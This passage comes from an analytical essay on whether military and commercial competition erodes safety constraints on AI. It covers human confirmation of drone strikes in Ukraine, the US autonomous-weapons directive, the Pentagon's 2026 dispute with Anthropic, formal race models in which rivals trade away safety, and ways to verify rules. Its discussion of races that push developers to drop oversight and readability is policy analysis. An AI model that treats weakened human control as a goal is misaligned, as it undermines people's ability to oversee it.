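Hanson's preferred order of events, in which emulations come first, also looks unlikely, because capable AI models have already arrived. But these models keep more of the human framework than he expected of ordinary software. They learned from human text, accept instructions in everyday language and can use tools made for people. Language models may therefore provide some of the continuity he hoped to get from emulations.

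A commenter on Hanson's post asked how horses had lastingly influenced transport in ways that cars alone would not have. The reply was that horses' needs were so close to ours that people had changed little to accommodate them. Roads, stables and delivery routes once had to suit horses, but cars could use the same roads, so the roads did not keep horses in use. Workplaces designed for people may likewise fail to protect human-like minds if other AI systems can work in them.

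### Cheaper translation

AI may also weaken lock-in by helping to rewrite old systems, since that work is a large part of the cost of switching. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its core systems, and few other banks wanted to do the same.

AI has already greatly reduced the labor needed for simpler conversions. In 2024, Amazon reported that its AI tool had cut the time to move a typical program to a newer version of Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours, and estimated that this had saved 4,500 developer-years of work. A 2025 Google study describes moving much of the company's software from x86 to ARM, which took almost 40,000 code changes. The study found that translating compiled programs was no longer the main difficulty, because Google could recompile nearly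 everything from source code. It also found that AI could do much of the remaining repair work.

These cases are easier than replacing an old bank system because both companies had the source code and good automated tests. A bank may depend on rules that nobody wrote down. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system in 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Even if AI can write a replacement in a day, the bank still has to find out whether it works, so checking becomes a larger part of the switching cost as writing code gets cheaper. Readable code makes checking easier, so it keeps some of its value as long as people still do that work.

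## Military competition and rules that bind all rivals

If competition eliminates constrained systems anywhere, we might expect it to do so among armed forces, because an army whose weapons are slower or less accurate than its enemy's may lose a war. A bank, by contrast, can run an inefficient program for decades because the waste rarely threatens the bank's survival.

However, military competition can take much longer than a market to expose a poor design, because customers try commercial products every day while most armies go years without fighting a capable enemy. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the American drone maker Skydio. Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. In Ukraine, Russian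 jamming cut the drone's radio link and shortened its range. Skydio's teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and produced a drone that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

Secrecy also slows selection, because an army usually has to capture an enemy's weapon to study it, while a company can buy its rival's product. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. But secrecy can also make a government drop a constraint sooner, if it wrongly believes its enemy already has.

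Once a war is likely, speed matters more than price. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, justified the new command by saying that military purchasing had not kept pace with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that followed two months later.

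### What human control costs a drone

Human control is the most disputed constraint on weapons, and it adds time rather than computation. Suppose a program takes 0.1 seconds to identify a target and a person takes 5 seconds to confirm it. The process then takes 51 times as long as the program would alone, but k is still 1 because the program does no extra computation. Extra chips and better algorithms can't make the person faster, so the formula that converts a penalty into months of progress doesn't apply to this delay.

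The war in Ukraine shows how much such a delay can matter. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a vehicle moving at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres. Russian jammers around valuable equipment also cut the radio link when the drone is within about 200 to 300 metres of it, which is when the pilot needs the link most.

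Automatic terminal guidance takes over for this last part of the flight:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video.
2. The pilot confirms the target and locks the drone onto it, on average from about 1 km away in combat.
3. A program on the drone follows the target through the camera and steers towards it without needing the radio link.

The table gives success rates from CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The last column is the average number of drones needed per successful strike, which is 1 divided by the success rate.

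| Final approach | Successful strikes, % | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, typical pilot | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilot | 30–50 | 2–3.3 |
| Automatic | 70–80 | 1.3–1.4 |

At the middle of these ranges, an army that uses only manual control needs five times as many drones as one that uses automatic guidance, or about twice as many if all its pilots are highly skilled. Manual drones need less compute because they can fly without an AI chip. If a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $200, each successful strike costs about $3,300 with a typical pilot and $930 with automatic guidance. The module also saves training time, since soldiers can learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day.

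These are estimates from people in the field, some of whom sell the modules, and nobody randomly assigned the two kinds of drone to similar targets. A strike also counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, which may not be a tank's weakest spot. But an army short of soldiers would find even half the estimated advantage hard to ignore.

Even so, automatic guidance spread slowly at first. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. According to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, large-scale use of strike drones that home in on targets semi-autonomously and have a range of 30 to 200 km began in late 2025. Russian developers also announced serial production of a drone with automatic homing, the Tyuvik, in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

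In both countries' systems, a person still picks the target. Ukrainian forces gave up human control in the final seconds, where it caused most of the failures, and kept it for the decision to attack, where it hinders them less and a mistake could kill people on their own side. This arrangement requires a working radio link when the person chooses the target. If jammers reached well beyond the distance at which a drone can lock on, many more strikes would fail for an army that required a person to confirm each target. At least one of the Ukrainian manufacturers CSIS interviewed is already working on drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

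### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat is another case in which human reactions may be too slow. In August 2020, the military research agency DARPA held a contest between AI programs in simulated dogfights. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The program always had its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee. It also won with head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because they risk a collision.

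DARPA then moved to real aircraft, where those rules applied. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, some of them against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but didn't have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA didn't say who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing. In 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing had an AI program fly a Gripen fighter in exercises against another real Gripen, again with a safety pilot on board.

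A real dogfight followed about three years after the simulated victory. The air force accepted that delay, and the limits on how the programs could fly, to avoid losing aircraft and pilots. The simulated result therefore overstates how much an air force could gain right away by removing people from the cockpit.

### Why armed forces pay for control

Armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that behave predictably. When the US military rushed from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. During the Cold War, it fitted nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a secret code, although entering one takes time in a crisis. But President Eisenhower also allowed commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him. He did so because he feared that communications might fail, even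 though he knew it made an accidental war more likely. Both decisions concerned the same kind of weapon, so the stakes alone don't determine whether a government chooses control or speed.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires senior officials to review them before development and again before use, on top of the testing that every weapon goes through. It exempts weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator, so it would not require the extra review for drones like those in Ukraine.

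The directive may have placed little burden on the Pentagon in its first decade. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that, by 2022, no part of the department had submitted a weapon for the full review. Commanders may have avoided autonomous weapons because of the review, or they may not have had any ready.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering an update to the directive within 90 days. The stated aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The memorandum also reversed several earlier oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

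Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that shorter testing and less human judgement could endanger American troops and their allies. This argument appeals to military self-interest in peacetime as well as in war, because getting a weapon sooner doesn't help if it fires on its own side. The memorandum's supporters can answer that troops also die when a weapon arrives after the enemy's. Yearly reviews will now tie the rule to progress in AI, so the Pentagon could accept less delay each time the technology improves.

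### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic as a supplier because of restrictions on its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 but later refused to drop terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused on 26 February, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

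An appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon gave up one of the leading models because it wanted to decide for itself how to use AI, not because the design was inefficient. The restrictions were in the contract and required no extra compute. A buyer that cares so much about control might well pay for a model whose reasoning its own staff can read. But it may refuse any constraint that lets the supplier overrule it, even one with a k of 1. Developers who hope to sell safer systems to armed forces therefore have to consider who will control those systems.

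### A race in which cutting corners helps

So far, the evidence concerns single armies and single buyers. A model of a race can show how much caution rivals give up in response to each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely.
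- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first and wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

The number e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

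Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

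s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the most risks, because they have little other chance of winning.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake by setting its own just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The leader can choose a higher level when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

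The table shows the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. So does knowledge of capabilities, since the risk is always lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that case, because people didn't know how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores for every new model, so the last column probably describes them better, though armies reveal much less.

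We can use the model to estimate whether a race removes a constraint. Suppose that complete safety multiplies a team's compute needs by k, and that the most capable team could be R times as efficient as the least capable. The model subtracts the safety penalty from capability, so we take logarithms of these ratios, which gives μ = ln R ÷ ln k. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, all teams keep the constraint if k is at most R^(1/(en)). If R is 6 and enmity is at its maximum, that limit is about 2.4 for two teams and 1.4 for five. So even when the winner takes everything, rivals may keep a constraint if its compute penalty is small compared with the differences in their capability.

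The model is greatly simplified. In it, each team chooses once and can't wait, all teams are equally hostile, and capability is a matter of luck. Safety also always slows a team down in the model, although some precautions that armies take make their weapons work better.

### When rivals can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, changes the race by letting each of two states wait until it understands a technology better. The states learn at a pace that depends on chance, and the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. A more capable version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

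The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Suppose that the two states are level and both are waiting. Each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects −e/2. Now let one of them consider deploying an early version, which will end the race in that period with probability p, including a probability d of disaster. Deploying removes the expected loss of e/2 with probability p, and costs 1 with probability d. Waiting is therefore better as long as

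d ≥ p × e ÷ 2

If p is 20% and e is 0.5, both states wait as long as the risk of disaster is at least 5%. If engineers reduce that risk to 4%, both deploy, and up to a fifth of such races could end in disaster (4% out of 20%), compared with none before. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A constraint that makes AI only somewhat safer could therefore lead governments to use systems they would otherwise have left alone. Once both states are deploying, further improvements reduce the danger.

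Their other main result is that a state that has fallen behind gambles on a version it barely understands if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a chance. The race then becomes safer if that state catches up. A state that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win by gambling, waits instead, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every increase in the lead makes the leader safer, but here a larger lead can also provoke the rival into dropping its own precautions.

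People behaved similarly in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who weren't. Participants also adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier ones. This suggests that a leader's careful behaviour could encourage caution in others if they can see it, although players of a laboratory game have far less to lose than governments.

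### What a lead can buy

A leading developer can pay for a constraint and still not fall behind. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a lead of L months covers a penalty of

k = g^(L/12)

This is the earlier delay formula solved for k. The table gives the largest penalty that each lead covers.

| Lead | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
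| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 10 |

At g = 6, a three-month lead would have been enough to offset Anthropic's first filters, which had a k of 1.24, and a six-month lead would offset a readable model with a k of 2. When progress is faster, the same lead offsets a larger k.

A developer that uses up its whole lead this way is level with its rival, so any further setback puts the rival ahead. The lead can also shrink if someone steals or copies the leader's methods. A developer with twice its rival's compute can absorb twice the penalty. With a three-month lead as well, it could absorb a penalty k of about 3.1.

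None of this helps with the five seconds a person takes to confirm a target. A technological lead can make up for that delay only if the leader's weapons are better in some other way, such as detecting the enemy from farther away.

### Rules for everyone in a market

A rule can remove the disadvantage by putting the same burden on all rivals. How well this works depends on which rivals the rule doesn't cover and whether anyone can check that the others obey it.

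In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations have for decades required a lender that turns down an application to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty also applies to lenders that use opaque models and to foreign companies that lend to Americans, so almost no competitor is exempt.

A regulator can also test the reasons a lender gives. If the lender says an applicant had too much debt, the regulator can ask it to rerun the application with less debt and see whether the decision changes. This works for opaque models as well, so the law requires an explanation but not a readable design. Lenders also have little reason to evade this requirement, because readable models for tables of data are often about as accurate as opaque ones. The credit market shows that a shared duty to explain can last, but mainly where readable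 models lose little accuracy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the largest models. According to Constantin, developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act if it sells such models in Europe. But the act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and a developer can avoid its requirements by keeping a model out of Europe.

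The AI Office has some means of checking a report, since it can ask for documents and test the model itself. But a report takes almost no compute, and the code sets no minimum level of readability. A developer could truthfully report that its new model is much harder to read than the last one. Regulators would then at least know how far readability had declined.

### Proposals to slow the leading developers

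In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is not binding. It concerns the ability to slow down, which governments would need before they could agree to do so, and it describes verification as an unsolved problem.

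Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At g = 6, this wait is equivalent to a k of about 1.3 to 1.6. If the nearest rival not bound by the rule is more than three months behind, the developers bound by it could wait once and stay ahead.

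Two 90-day waits a year would put a developer up to six months further behind a rival not bound by the rule every year. That gap is equivalent to a k of 2.4 after one year and almost 6 after two. The actual gap would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

American legislation would bind American laboratories, but not developers in China and elsewhere unless their governments agreed to similar rules, and it might not cover secret military projects. Evaluators inside a laboratory could check compliance much better than a regulator who reads reports, because they could see which model is doing the research, but they would need access to internal systems that companies guard closely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. A small developer would indeed find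 it harder than Anthropic to pay for assessments and evaluators, unless the rules applied only above a certain capability level.

### Agreements between states

States have no regulator above them, so an agreement between them has to be worth keeping for each side. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons. The leader loses part of its lead, and the other state has a reason to comply because it would lose the shared knowledge if it broke the pact.

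Inspectors would find it harder to verify a rule requiring human control of weapons than a limit on nuclear material. They can measure uranium, and a reactor is hard to hide. But a drone that waits for a person to choose its target may have the same camera, chip and motors as one that chooses for itself, and a software update can turn one into the other. Encryption that protects the software from the enemy also hides it from inspectors. A state could let inspectors watch exercises or examine records of past strikes, but it would have to reveal how its weapons work. It could still change the software on the first day of a war.
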